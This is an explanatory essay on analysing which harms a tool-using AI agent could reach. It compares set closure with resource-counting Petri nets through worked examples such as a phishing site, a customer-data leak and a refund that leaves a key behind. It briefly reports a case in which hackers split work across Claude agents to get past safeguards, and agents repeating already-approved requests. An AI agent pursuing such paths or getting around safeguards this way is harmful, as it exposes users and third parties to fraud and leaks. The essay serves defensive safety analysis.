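# Whether agent risk analysis needs resource-sensitive logics rather than set closure

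## The question and the terms it needs

Agent risk analysis is the attempt to work out, before an AI agent is deployed, which harmful outcomes it could cause. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts through tools, for example by sending email, running code, renting servers or making payments. Part of the analysis concerns inclination, or whether the agent would try to do something harmful. The rest concerns means, or whether the agent could reach a harmful outcome from its starting point if it tried, was hijacked or made a mistake.

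That is a search problem. The analyst writes down what the agent starts with, the rules by which some things make other things possible, and the outcomes that must not happen, then looks for a path from the start to any forbidden outcome. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, treats the safety of multi-agent systems the same way, using the agents' capabilities and a set of forbidden states to compute what the agents can collectively reach. (Datalog is a logic language of if-then rules.) A *capability* is anything an agent has or can do that a rule may take as a precondition, such as a login or a rented server. A *rule* is a statement that certain inputs together make certain outputs available.

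This leaves open what happens to an input after a rule uses it. An agent can log in with the same password again, but it can't spend the same ten dollars again.

### Ten dollars and two purchases

Take an agent with 10 dollars in a prepaid account. A server costs 6 dollars and a domain name costs 6 dollars. The forbidden outcome is a phishing site, a fake login page that collects strangers' passwords, and it needs both. An analyst who works with plain facts might write two rules:

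- at least 6 dollars → server
- at least 6 dollars → domain name

The agent has at least 6 dollars, so it can buy the server. The method never removes a fact from the list, so "at least 6 dollars" is still there, and the agent can buy the domain name too. The method therefore counts the phishing site as reachable. An analyst who tracks the money subtracts 6 from 10 after the first purchase and finds 4 left, which is too little for the second. The agent can buy either item but not both, so the phishing site is not reachable.

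Lincoln (1992), in *Linear Logic*, illustrates this old logic puzzle with a vending machine. If a dollar buys a pack of Marlboros and a dollar buys a pack of Camels, it follows in classical logic that a dollar buys both. Lincoln traces the problem to the word "and", which can mean "I have both" or "I have a choice". Linear logic has a separate symbol for each meaning, and its proofs must use each assumption exactly once unless a special mark makes it reusable.

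Replacing the fact "at least 6 dollars" with the exact balance doesn't fix the problem. The agent starts with "balance 10", and either purchase adds "balance 4", but "balance 10" remains, so the analysis still allows the other purchase from the old balance. The analyst can get the right answer by making each fact describe a whole situation: "10 dollars, nothing bought", "4 dollars and a server", "4 dollars and a domain name". No rule leads from any of these to a situation with both items. But the analyst then needs a separate fact for every basket of items the agent can afford, and with 20 different items on sale there are $2^{20}$ possible baskets, about a million.

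The usual solution is to count copies. A *set* records only whether something is in it, so adding a second dollar doesn't change it. A *multiset* also records how many copies there are, so ten dollars and four dollars are different multisets. A rule on multisets removes its inputs and adds its outputs, and it applies only if there are enough copies of each input to remove.

Chen, Fu and Fu (2026) study a minimal version of this idea in *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete*. Each type of resource is a counter that may never drop below zero, and each rule adds a fixed list of whole numbers, some of them negative, to the counters. With counters for dollars, servers and domain names, the agent starts at $(10, 0, 0)$. Buying a server adds $(-6, 1, 0)$ and buying a domain name adds $(-6, 0, 1)$. If the agent buys the server first, it reaches $(4, 1, 0)$.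 It cannot then buy the domain name, because that would lead to $(-2, 1, 1)$, where the dollar counter is below zero. Vector addition systems have essentially the same expressive power as Petri nets, which engineers use to model workflows and protocols as tokens moving between places.

A capability is *persistent* if it is still available after use, and *consumable* if use reduces or removes it. A reusable login and a copy of a leaked database are persistent, while money, hours of rented compute and a single-use approval code are consumable. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents rules as edges of a hypergraph and explicitly treats capabilities as persistent ("once derived, always available"), which Spera identifies as a difference from Petri nets. Such an analysis produces the *set closure*, which is everything derivable from a starting set of facts when rules may apply any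 number of times and no fact ever goes away.

Set closure is *monotone*, meaning that giving the agent something extra at the start, such as another login, never removes anything it could already derive. Money is also monotone when the question is whether the agent can get *at least* certain things, because with 15 dollars the agent can do whatever it could do with 10 and have 5 left. The difference is that in a set closure the agent's holdings only grow, so it can reach together any two outcomes it can reach separately. In an account, holdings can shrink, so the agent can get either the server or the domain name but not both.

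### False alarms and missed harms

Both methods show that the agent can buy nothing with less than 6 dollars and can buy both items with 12 dollars or more. For budgets in between, the methods disagree, and the set closure is wrong.

Set closure can overstate what an agent can do, but it can't understate it. Suppose we follow any real sequence of purchases step by step in the set closure. Each real step had its inputs when it happened. The set closure started from the same things and has lost none of them, including money, so it contains those inputs too and allows the same step. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is an *over-approximation*.

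A *false alarm* is a harm that is reachable in the analysis but not in fact. A *missed harm* is reachable in fact but not in the analysis. An over-approximation can produce false alarms but no missed harms. Set closure is guaranteed to miss no harms only if the analyst's rules are complete and no rule depends on something being absent. A forgotten rule can cause any method to miss a harm. As an example of the second condition, if a monitoring service shuts down when the account is empty, a method in which money never runs out will miss that harm.

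In a safety verdict, missing a harm is a worse error than raising a false alarm. If the analysis wrongly calls a harm "unreachable", someone may deploy the agent with no guard on that path, and the first sign of the mistake may be the harm itself. An engineer usually reviews a false alarm before anything happens, and can rule the path out after checking the resources it requires. This is a good reason to start from an over-approximation and to want an argument before giving it up.

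Second looks still take staff time, and a cautious team may skip them and withhold a tool that the agent could safely have had. A reviewer who has already dismissed forty paths because the agent couldn't afford them will read the forty-first less carefully, even though it may be a real risk. Cutting the agent's budget from 1,000 dollars to 10 also closes the phishing path but leaves the set closure unchanged. A spending limit is one of the easiest controls to put on an agent, yet an analysis by set closure shows no benefit from it until the limit falls below the price of a single item.

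A verdict of "unreachable" based on counting is only as reliable as its figures, here the 10-dollar budget and the 6-dollar price. If a registrar is selling domain names for 3 dollars this week, or the account holds a forgotten 5-dollar credit, the agent can buy both items, and the more precise method misses a harm that set closure would have flagged.

The first question is whether counting resources changes the verdict on the harms the analyst is worried about. It does with 10 dollars but not with 12. The second is whether, where the verdict does change, the change justifies the extra work and computation. The analyst has to find the numbers and keep them right, and the added computation can range from negligible to infeasible.

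### A scale for how hard a problem is

Computer scientists grade a problem by how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows with input size, taking the worst case at each size. For an agent model, size is roughly how much the analyst has written down to describe the capabilities, rules and amounts. A problem is *complete* for a grade if it belongs to that grade and is as hard as any other problem in it.

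**Linear time** is the lowest level on the scale, where doubling the size of the model roughly doubles the work. Set closure belongs here because Spera gives an algorithm for it whose running time grows as $n + mk$, for $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules with at most $k$ preconditions each. A model with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four preconditions takes about 21,000 elementary steps, which a laptop finishes too quickly for anyone to notice.

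**NP** contains the problems where checking a proposed solution is quick, though finding one may not be. An example close to budgeting is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of prices adds up to exactly a given total. Checking a selection takes only addition, but 60 items allow $2^{60}$ selections, and the best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ items, which here is about a billion. The textbook NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula of a certain simple form true. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in November 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Another Step Towards Optiland* on the blog Computational Complexity.

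Just over a week earlier, in late October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an AI-made proof. Theorists had long worked on this assumption, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some fixed $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. This changes nothing for someone analysing an agent. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that even the version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an October post on the same blog, Computational Complexity, Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many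 variables.

**PSPACE** is the class of problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, which can be erased and reused, and no limit on time. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, since one can try the candidate solutions one after another in the same memory. A typical PSPACE problem is whether the player to move can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. There are far too many lines of play to store at once, but one can follow each to its end, note the result and erase the line before starting the next.

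A problem in **EXPSPACE** may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model, so a few more lines in the model can double the memory needed. It has been proved that no method solves an EXPSPACE-complete problem with only polynomial memory on every input. One of the most natural questions about consumables is *coverability*, the question of whether an agent can end up with at least a given amount of each resource. It is EXPSPACE-complete when the model may have any number of resource types.

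**Ackermann-complete** problems are much harder, with worst-case difficulty that grows like the Ackermann function. Repeated addition is multiplication, repeated multiplication is exponentiation, and repeated exponentiation gives towers such as $2^{2^{2^{2}}}$, which is 65,536. Adding one more 2 to that tower gives a number with 19,729 digits. The Ackermann function moves to a faster kind of growth each time its input goes up by one, so it eventually overtakes every operation in this series. Quanta Magazine's *An Easy-Sounding Problem Yields Numbers Too Big for Our Universe* introduces an Ackermann-complete problem with a kindergartner named Alice, who has two apples, wants an orange, and has classmates who trade fruit at fixed rates. The general problem is to decide, for any number of fruits and any list of trades, whether Alice can finish with exactly one orange and nothing left over. In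 the theory of Petri nets, this exact version is called *reachability*, a narrower use of the word than the everyday one. Its difficulty stayed open for decades until, as Chen and colleagues recount, two independent proofs in 2021 showed that it is Ackermann-complete.

**Undecidable** problems are harder than all of these, because no procedure always finishes with the right answer, however much time and memory it gets. Provability in full propositional linear logic is undecidable, as Lincoln reports, although it is decidable in several smaller fragments.

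These grades describe the worst inputs, so they can overstate the difficulty of a particular one. Whether the agent can finish with exactly one server, one domain name and no money is an instance of an Ackermann-complete problem, yet simple subtraction settles it. The number of resource types also matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues prove that with five counters the exact question is only PSPACE-complete, which is far below Ackermann-complete but still doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

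## Computing reach from reusable facts

An analyst can begin with the set closure, which needs no prices or balances. Many of its rules need several inputs at once. For example, an agent needs both a database password and a connection to the database to get customer records. An ordinary graph can't show this directly, because each arrow runs from one point to one other. Two arrows into "customer records", one from the password and one from the connection, would mean that either is enough. Spera uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can run from a set of inputs $S$ to a set of outputs $T$. Once the agent has everything in $S$, the rule fires and the agent also has everything in $T$.

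To compute the closure of a starting set $A$, let $C_0 = A$. Each round adds the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present:

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{\,T : (S,T) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\,\}$$

The computation stops when a round adds no new capabilities. With $n$ capabilities, at most $n$ rounds can come before that, because each adds at least one capability. The order in which the rules fire does not affect the result, because no rule removes an input that another rule needs.

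### A small closure by hand

Suppose an office agent starts with a login to the company's code repository, a login to the machine that builds its software, and a mailbox. The forbidden outcome is a public leak of customer records. The analyst has found five rules:

1. repository login → database password (someone left it in a configuration file)
2. build-machine login → database connection
3. database password + database connection → customer records
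4. mailbox → forum account (the forum confirms new accounts by email)
5. customer records + forum account → public leak

In the first round, rules 1, 2 and 4 fire, which gives the agent the password, the connection and the forum account. Rule 3 fires in the second round and rule 5 in the third. A fourth round adds nothing, so the closure contains all eight capabilities, including the leak. Every input here is reusable, so counting resources would not change the result.

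Working in rounds is wasteful on a large model, because each round rereads every rule, even if only one of them can fire. Spera gives an algorithm that avoids this with a counter for each rule and a list of capabilities still to process. Each counter starts at the number of inputs the rule needs. The program takes a capability off the list, finds the rules that use it as an input and lowers their counters by one. When a counter reaches zero the rule fires, and any output that the agent didn't already have goes on the list. For the office agent, the run looks like this:

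| Taken off the list | Counter lowered | New capability |
|---|---|---|
| repository login | rule 1, from 1 to 0 | database password |
| build-machine login | rule 2, from 1 to 0 | database connection |
| mailbox | rule 4, from 1 to 0 | forum account |
| database password | rule 3, from 2 to 1 | none |
| database connection | rule 3, from 1 to 0 | customer records |
| forum account | rule 5, from 2 to 1 | none |
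| customer records | rule 5, from 1 to 0 | public leak |
| public leak | none | none |

The running time follows from counting these operations. Each capability goes on the list at most once, so there are at most $n$ removals. A rule with $k$ inputs has a counter that can drop at most $k$ times, so $m$ rules account for at most $mk$ reductions. This gives the $n + mk$ bound, which here comes to 8 removals and 7 reductions. The bound leaves out the work of adding outputs, which matters only if some rules have very long output lists. As the algorithm is written, the loop never processes a rule with no inputs, because its counter starts at zero, so the implementer has to add that rule's outputs to the starting set.

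The program can also record which rule first produced each capability. Those rules, in order, form a derivation, which Spera calls a certificate, and a reviewer can replay it step by step to confirm that each rule had its inputs. Checking a certificate of $\ell$ steps takes about $\ell k$ operations. The certificate can also suggest repairs. For example, deleting the password from the configuration file removes rule 1 and so prevents the leak. For a verdict of "unreachable", the closure itself can serve as the certificate. The reviewer checks that it includes the starting set and nothing forbidden, and that no rule leads from inside it to something outside. Neither kind of certificate shows whether the analyst forgot a rule.

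### Two safe agents, one unsafe pair

Suppose the three logins are divided between two agents. A coding agent with the repository and build-machine logins can get the customer records but has nowhere to post them. A mail agent with the mailbox login can open a forum account but doesn't have the records. An audit of either agent alone finds no path to the leak, but rule 5 applies if the two can share what they have.

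Spera proves that safety is *non-compositional*, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. The proof uses three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, and the single rule $\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$. An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ can't reach anything else, but together the two agents reach $f$. This can't happen if every rule has just one input, because anything the pair could reach would then trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, and whichever agent held that capability could follow the chain alone.

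Spera presents this as the first formal proof of its kind. The result is mathematically slight, because any rule with an "and" in it has the property, but the advice that follows from it is sound. The closure should be computed from the combined holdings of all agents that can pass things to one another. The first lesson in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is also that safety is often non-compositional. It covers the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split its work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to other Claude agents. That case is related to the three-capability proof but isn't an instance of it, because the hackers split the work to get around safeguards, not to bring together capabilities that separate agents lacked.

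### Minimal unsafe sets

The office agent's three logins are unsafe together, and removing any one of them makes the rest safe. Spera calls such a collection a minimal unsafe set. If the analyst also allows intermediate capabilities as starting points, this small model has eleven minimal unsafe sets, including {customer records, mailbox} and the leak by itself. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities contain at least one minimal unsafe set.

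The idea has a precedent in *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (2019), where an attacker is a set of components under hostile control. An attacker is minimal for a requirement if it breaks the requirement and no proper subset of it does. As in Spera's setting, this definition is useful because a larger attacker can always copy the strategy of a smaller one it contains.

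Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete. A coNP-complete problem has a fast algorithm only if P equals NP, and this problem has one, so the theorem is wrong unless P equals NP. The algorithm computes the closure of the set and checks that it contains something forbidden. It then removes each element in turn and checks that the closure of what is left contains nothing forbidden. It doesn't need to try removing several elements at once, because that leaves a subset of a set already shown to be safe. For a set of 20 capabilities this takes 21 closures, or about 441,000 steps in a model with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 four-input rules. Spera's hardness proof starts from a problem that is easy in the same way, and the follow-up paper on Datalog repeats the coNP-completeness claim.

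The whole family of minimal unsafe sets can be hard to handle. Suppose a harm requires an agent to get past 20 checks, each of which accepts either of two credentials. Forty-one rules describe this, but there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets made of credentials alone. Spera proposes computing the family once, offline, and comparing each new group of agents against it. In this example, the comparison could involve over a million sets, while computing a fresh closure from the group's combined holdings takes about 120 steps to show whether the group can reach the harm.

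It is also hard to find the *smallest* unsafe set, which tells an analyst the fewest credentials a thief would have to steal. If one credential can open several checks, this becomes the hitting set problem, which is to pick the fewest items that include at least one from every group. Deciding whether a given number of items is enough is NP-complete. It is easy to find a *minimal* unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if any capability is removed. An analyst can start with any unsafe set, try removing each capability in turn, and leave it out if the rest is still unsafe. But the result depends on the order in which capabilities are tried, and it can be much larger than the smallest unsafe set.

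### Joint rules and increasing returns

A second theorem fails on Spera's own example. It concerns the *gain* from giving the agent extra capabilities $B$ on top of its starting set $A$, which is the number of capabilities this adds to the closure:

$$f(B) = |\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B)| - |\mathrm{cl}(A)|$$

Spera claims that this function is *submodular*, which means that a new item never adds more value when the agent already has more items. If a submodular function also never decreases as items are added, a greedy procedure that always takes the best next item reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible value.

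In the three-capability proof, starting with no capabilities, adding $u_1$ alone gains 1, adding $u_2$ alone gains 1, and adding both gains 3, because $f$ comes with them. So $u_2$ adds 1 on its own but 2 after $u_1$. Because returns increase, the greedy guarantee no longer holds. Suppose two capabilities jointly unlock 100 others but unlock nothing separately, while two different capabilities each unlock one other. An analyst who chooses two capabilities greedily takes the second pair and gains 4 in total, while the first pair would have gained 102.

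The theorem holds for single-input rules, since each capability adds a fixed set of others and overlaps between these sets can only reduce the total. The guarantee therefore applies to the ordinary graphs that Spera set out to replace. Neither mistake affects the closure algorithm, so a team that uses it only to find reachable harms can ignore both.

### The same rules as a Datalog program

The follow-up paper, also from March 2026, proves that these hypergraphs are equivalent to variable-free Datalog. Rule 3 becomes "has(password) and has(connection) imply has(records)", and one more rule derives "forbidden" from "has(leak)". A rule with several outputs becomes several rules with one output each. Running the program repeats the closure computation step for step, and any variable-free Datalog program can be translated back into a hypergraph.

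The equivalence also means that variable-free Datalog can express only questions whose answer never changes from yes to no when the agent gets more. It can't express whether the agent has an even number of approvals, for example. It can express "at least three of these five managers have approved" exactly, using ten rules, one for each group of three managers. The paper's claim that thresholds can't be expressed is therefore too pessimistic for conditions like this one.

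The paper's main practical promise is *incremental maintenance*, which means updating an analysis after a change without starting again. Adding a rule is simple. If any of its inputs are missing from the closure, nothing changes yet. If all are present, the program adds the outputs and continues computing the closure from there. Removing a rule takes more care, because a capability that depended on it may have another derivation. The standard Datalog method, called delete and rederive, first deletes everything that might have depended on the removed rule, then restores whatever the remaining rules still support.

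The paper bounds an update at $|\Delta| \cdot (n + mk)$ steps, where $\Delta$ is the set of affected capabilities. Computing a new closure takes only $n + mk$ steps, so for a plain verdict this bound is no better than starting over. The savings apply to a longer report, which Spera calls the safe audit surface. It also covers rules that are one input short and the additions that would extend the agent's reach the most. Producing it can require a separate closure for every capability the agent doesn't yet have. In the model with 1,000 capabilities, that is at most about 21 million steps, which is still little work for a laptop. The paper's proof that these savings can grow without limit is also flawed, because it uses a family of models in which the starting set already reaches everything, leaving no additions to evaluate.

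### How common joint inputs are

Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 trajectories (records of an agent's successive tool calls) from two public benchmarks. At least one appeared in 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, whose tasks use several web services, and 36.5% in TaskBench, whose tasks come with a graph of the tool calls they need.

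TaskBench's graphs provide the correct dependencies directly. For ToolBench, a program inferred them, and two annotators checked a tenth of the trajectories by hand. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but Spera concedes that the program could still overcount or undercount dependencies. The paper reports no results from a planned replication on two more benchmarks.

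A related figure is less reliable. Spera reports that, on traces with delays between calls, a planner with a fixed order of steps ignored a joint precondition in 38.2% of the joint cases. The subset with delays supposedly consists of 280 ToolBench trajectories with joint dependencies, but only 237 of the 500 ToolBench trajectories (47.4%) have such dependencies.

The Datalog paper reports the same 42.6%, with the same interval and total of 900, but describes it as coming from customer sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities. The two descriptions are unlikely to both be right. The benchmark version is more credible because it includes named datasets and a labelling procedure.

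Whatever their origin, the figures support using rules with several inputs, but they don't measure consumption. A step that needs a login and a search result counts the same as one that needs a voucher and a payment, although only the second uses anything up. The data therefore doesn't show how often a real agent's path to harm depends on something consumable.

### The precedent in network security

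Security researchers were computing closures like these two decades earlier to find out how far an intruder could get into a network. In *MulVAL*, Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) wrote their analysis in Datalog with variables, so one rule covers every machine. Under a typical rule, an attacker can run code on a host if five conditions hold: a program on the host has a known flaw, the flaw lets a remote attacker gain privileges, the program runs as a network service, the attacker can reach its port, and the attacker is malicious. Scanners, a vulnerability database and the firewall settings supply most of the facts.

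In one of their examples, an attacker breaks into the web server through a flaw in its software. The firewall lets the web server connect to the file server, so the attacker uses a second flaw to take over the file server. Staff workstations run programs stored there, which the attacker can now replace. When an employee starts one of the altered programs, the attacker can read the confidential project plan. The researchers then moved the web pages, blocked traffic from the outer zone to the internal one, and reran the analysis, which found no violation.

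They also ran the tool on part of a real network with about 700 users. It found four flaws on the workstations, only one of which an outsider could exploit. The other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted users had. The administrators patched the dangerous flaw and could leave the others unpatched, since fixing them would have meant restarting machines that ran for months at a time.

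On a 2005 desktop computer, the analysis took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 hosts and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, so doubling the hosts roughly quadrupled the time. This is probably because the linear bound applies to rules without variables, and each rule with variables expands into one such rule for every matching combination of hosts and programs. The tool was also fast enough for "what if" questions. With 1,000 hosts and 20 kinds of software, it took 273 seconds to try every pair of programs as if both had an undiscovered flaw. An analyst can test an agent's tools the same way, by adding a hypothetical capability and recomputing the closure.

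Ou and colleagues had no rules for flaws that only leak or corrupt data, so they could handle only 169 of the 202 Red Hat Linux flaws then in the public catalogue. The other 33 show how a closure can miss harms when rules are missing. They did use negation, since they defined a violation as any access that the policy does *not* allow. This is harmless because they compare the result with a fixed list only after the closure is complete.

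The approach depends on what they call the monotonicity property, the assumption that gaining privileges never makes an attacker less able to launch further attacks. Once the analysis has established that an attacker can control a server, that fact stays true. They made this assumption to reduce computation. The main alternative, model checking, examines the possible sequences of states of the whole network, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of machines. Under monotonicity, the order of the attacks doesn't matter, so the analysis can track separate facts instead, and their number grows only polynomially. They also judged that network security needs only a small part of what model checking can do.

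Critics replied that the assumption leaves out real attacks. An exploit can crash the service it goes through, and an intruder moving through a network may return to machines visited earlier. A monotone analysis cannot represent either. Ignoring the crash can only cause a false alarm, provided nothing useful to the attacker depends on the service being down. Ignoring the return visit changes the result only if being on one machine means giving up another, since otherwise the attacker still has the earlier access. By 2005, researchers had also tried a compromise that let attacks remove facts. They found fast algorithms for sets of rules that don't interfere with one another, and optimisations for the remaining cases.

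Monotonicity is often nearly true of network privileges, because an intruder with a stolen password can usually log in again. It fits less well for an agent with a spending limit or a single-use approval. According to Spera, the same assumption reduces the complexity of planning from PSPACE to polynomial time.

The Datalog paper lists revocable capabilities among the things its results don't cover. If an operator removes the office agent's mailbox before the run, the analyst can delete it from the starting set and recompute the closure. If the operator removes it during the run, after the agent has opened its forum account, the same calculation wrongly shows the leak as unreachable.

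## Deciding what is used up and building a Petri net

Unlike the mailbox, which an operator would take away, money and single-use approvals disappear because the agent uses them. To count them, an analyst first decides how each item on the list behaves, including items the agent doesn't have yet but could get through a rule.

### Sorting the items

Three questions cover most items:

1. *After the agent uses it once, is there less of it left?* If not, the item is persistent. If there is, it is consumable.
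2. *Does the missing amount come back simply because time passes?* If so, the consumable is *renewable*, like a limit of 50 calls a day to a mapping service.
3. *Would it stop working at some point even if nobody used it?* If so, it is *expiring*, like a login that lapses on Friday.

Whether an item expires is separate from whether it is used up. *An Authorization Logic with Explicit Time* (DeYoung, Garg and Pfenning) uses different kinds of statement for letting Alice enter Bob's office any number of times during an interval and for letting her enter exactly once. A login and a voucher for one free server hour may both expire on Friday, but the login is persistent and the voucher is consumable. In a first model, the analyst can ignore expiry. This can only add false alarms, unless some harm depends on an item having expired.

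**Money** is consumable, but it often has two limits. *Project Scheduling with Continuously-Divisible, Doubly Constrained Resources* gives money and energy as typical examples of resources that are limited both at every moment and in total. A card with a $100 balance and a $20 daily cap therefore needs two counters, and each purchase subtracts from both. Refunds and earnings can add money, and each needs its own rule.

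Compute hours are consumable if the agent has paid for a fixed number of them. A job only occupies the machine it runs on, so the analyst can write one rule that takes the machine when the job starts and another that returns it when the job ends.

Clock time works as an ordinary consumable only if the agent does one thing at a time. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives an agent separate budgets for text tokens, calls to outside services, web searches, seconds of computing and dollars, but treats the length of the run as a separate limit. This division is sensible because two three-hour jobs running side by side use six compute hours but only three hours of clock time. An analyst who subtracts six hours from the time before a deadline may wrongly conclude that the agent can't finish.

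How to model **quotas** depends on how many calendar days the run touches. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) separates renewable resources, whose capacity is available anew in each period, from non-renewable ones, whose capacity is available once for the whole planning horizon. If a run begins and ends on the same day, a quota of 50 calls a day is a total of 50 calls. A run that crosses midnight touches two days, even if it lasts only two hours. If a run touches three days, the analyst can give the agent 150 calls at the start. The model would then allow 120 calls on the first day, which the real service would refuse. This may cause a false alarm, but the model leaves out nothing that the agent can do.

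**Credentials** need the most care, because a signed credential is data that can easily be copied, even if it is marked "single use". Bowers, Bauer and colleagues point out in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* that a client could therefore pay for several jobs with the same payment credential. In their system, each consumable credential names a *ratifier*, a party that must approve every use and keeps count. Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, in *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, keep the record in a database that their file system checks during file access. If no party or system keeps such a record, the analyst should treat the credential as persistent.

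What the issuer counts also matters. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, ran agents 10,152 times with timeouts, lost replies and other uncertain outcomes. In 39.8% of the runs, the agent repeated a request that the user had already approved, and an issuer that tracked only the numbers on its single-use tokens issued a new token each time.

### Places, transitions and tokens

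A Petri net has a *place* for each kind of item and a *transition* for each rule. The number of tokens in a place is how much of that item the agent has. (These tokens are counters, not the pieces of text that language models process.) *Petri Nets* (Esparza, 2019) defines a weighted version, in which a net consists of a finite set $P$ of places, a finite set $T$ of transitions and a weight function $W$. The input weight $W(p,t)$ is the number of tokens that transition $t$ takes from place $p$, and the output weight $W(t,p)$ is the number it puts there. Both weights are whole numbers, zero or more.

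A *marking* $M$ gives the number of tokens in every place at one moment. Transition $t$ can fire at $M$ if every place has enough tokens:

$$M(p) \ge W(p,t) \quad \text{for every place } p$$

Firing it leads to a new marking $M'$:

$$M'(p) = M(p) - W(p,t) + W(t,p)$$

For a purchase that takes 6 tokens from the money place, this is the same subtraction as in the example with ten dollars.

The ban on negative weights matters in real software too. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that delegates work to another agent also transfers part of its budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so transferring a negative share increased the delegating agent's budget. The next version fixed this.

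A persistent capability is a token that a transition takes and puts back. If a data export needs a login, both $W(\text{login}, \text{export})$ and $W(\text{export}, \text{login})$ are 1. The transition *tests* the login, meaning that it can't fire without the login but leaves the number of logins the same. This is why a net stores input and output weights separately. If the analyst recorded only the change that each rule makes, the entry for the login would be zero, as if the export didn't need it.

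Set closure is the special case in which every transition puts back every token it takes. In that case, a place that has a token never becomes empty, so the places that can hold a token are exactly the items in the closure. The analyst can therefore keep the rules from the first pass and change only the ones that use something up.

### Ten units of money and one approval

The running example is an office agent with 10 units of money, one approval for a single data export, and a reusable login to the customer database. The harm is a public leak of customer records. There are four transitions:

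- rent a server: 6 money → 1 server
- open a publishing account: 6 money → 1 account
- export data: 1 approval + 1 login → 1 login + 1 data
- leak: 1 server + 1 account + 1 data → 1 data + 1 leak

The leak consumes the server and the account because their providers close them once the records appear. The data survives because the agent still has its copy. Whether the leak consumes its inputs or only tests for them doesn't affect whether it can happen once, but it would matter if the analyst were asking about two leaks.

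Set closure ignores the amounts. It adds the server, the account and the data in its first round and the leak in its second, so it counts the harm as reachable.

To check the net, the analyst plays out every order of firing. Esparza gives a short program for this. It keeps a list of markings to examine, starting with the initial one. It takes a marking off the list, fires each transition that can fire there, and adds any marking it hasn't met before. Here it finds six markings:

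| What has fired | Money | Approval | Server | Account | Data | What can fire next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | rent, open, export |
| rent | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | export |
| open | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | export |
| export | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | rent, open |
| rent and export | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| open and export | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | nothing |

The agent has one login throughout. It can reach each of the last two rows in two orders, with the same result. No row has both a server and an account, so the leak can never fire, and the verdict from set closure was a false alarm. A shorter proof, which doesn't need the list, is that no transition increases the combined value of the agent's money and purchases.

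### An hour of work

In both dead ends the agent has 4 units of money and needs 6. Suppose it can also do one hour of paid work, such as labelling pictures. The analyst adds a place with one token for the hour and a transition that turns that token into 2 units of money.

The agent can now work first, which brings its money to 12, and then rent the server and open the account. It can also rent the server first, which leaves it with 4, work to get back to 6, and then open the account. Either way, it ends with no money and everything it needs for the leak. The four steps before the leak (working, renting, opening and exporting) can be arranged in 24 orders. The agent has enough money to complete 16 of them, those in which it works before its second purchase.

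Set closure gives the same result as before, but this time the result is correct. An analyst who counted the agent's money but not what it could earn by working would have missed the harm. If the hour of work paid only 1 unit, the agent would have 11 units and the leak would still be unreachable. If the agent could work unlimited hours, it could eventually afford any purchase, and counting its money would no longer rule anything out.

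### A key that survives the refund

Now take away the paid work and change what the agent gets when it rents the server. The provider also issues an access key, perhaps to a file-sharing service that comes with the server. The agent can return the server for a full refund, but nobody cancels the key. The leak needs the key instead of the server. Two transitions change and one is new:

- rent a server: 6 money → 1 server + 1 key
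- refund: 1 server → 6 money
- leak: 1 account + 1 key + 1 data → 1 key + 1 data + 1 leak

The agent rents the server and has 4 units left. It asks for the refund, which brings its money back to 10, and it still has the key. It opens the account for 6, exports the data and leaks it. The leak is reachable with the original 10 units, although the server and the account together cost 12.

A partial refund of at least 2 units also leaves enough for the account. A refund would not have helped in the original example, because the leak there needed the server, which the agent has to give back to get the refund. Here the path opens because the agent can keep something of value after it gets its money back. A limit on total spending that ignores refunds would close the path. Ye and Tan count consumption this way, as a running total that never falls, so the agent would have used 6 of its 10 units and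 could not spend another 6.

This variant also makes the program's list of markings infinite, because the agent can rent and return the server repeatedly and get another key each time. The program still finds the leak if it examines markings in order of the number of steps, but it would never stop if there were no leak to find. In this net, the leak only tests for one key, so the program can make the list finite by treating any number of keys above zero as one.

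### Refunds, free sign-ups and authority

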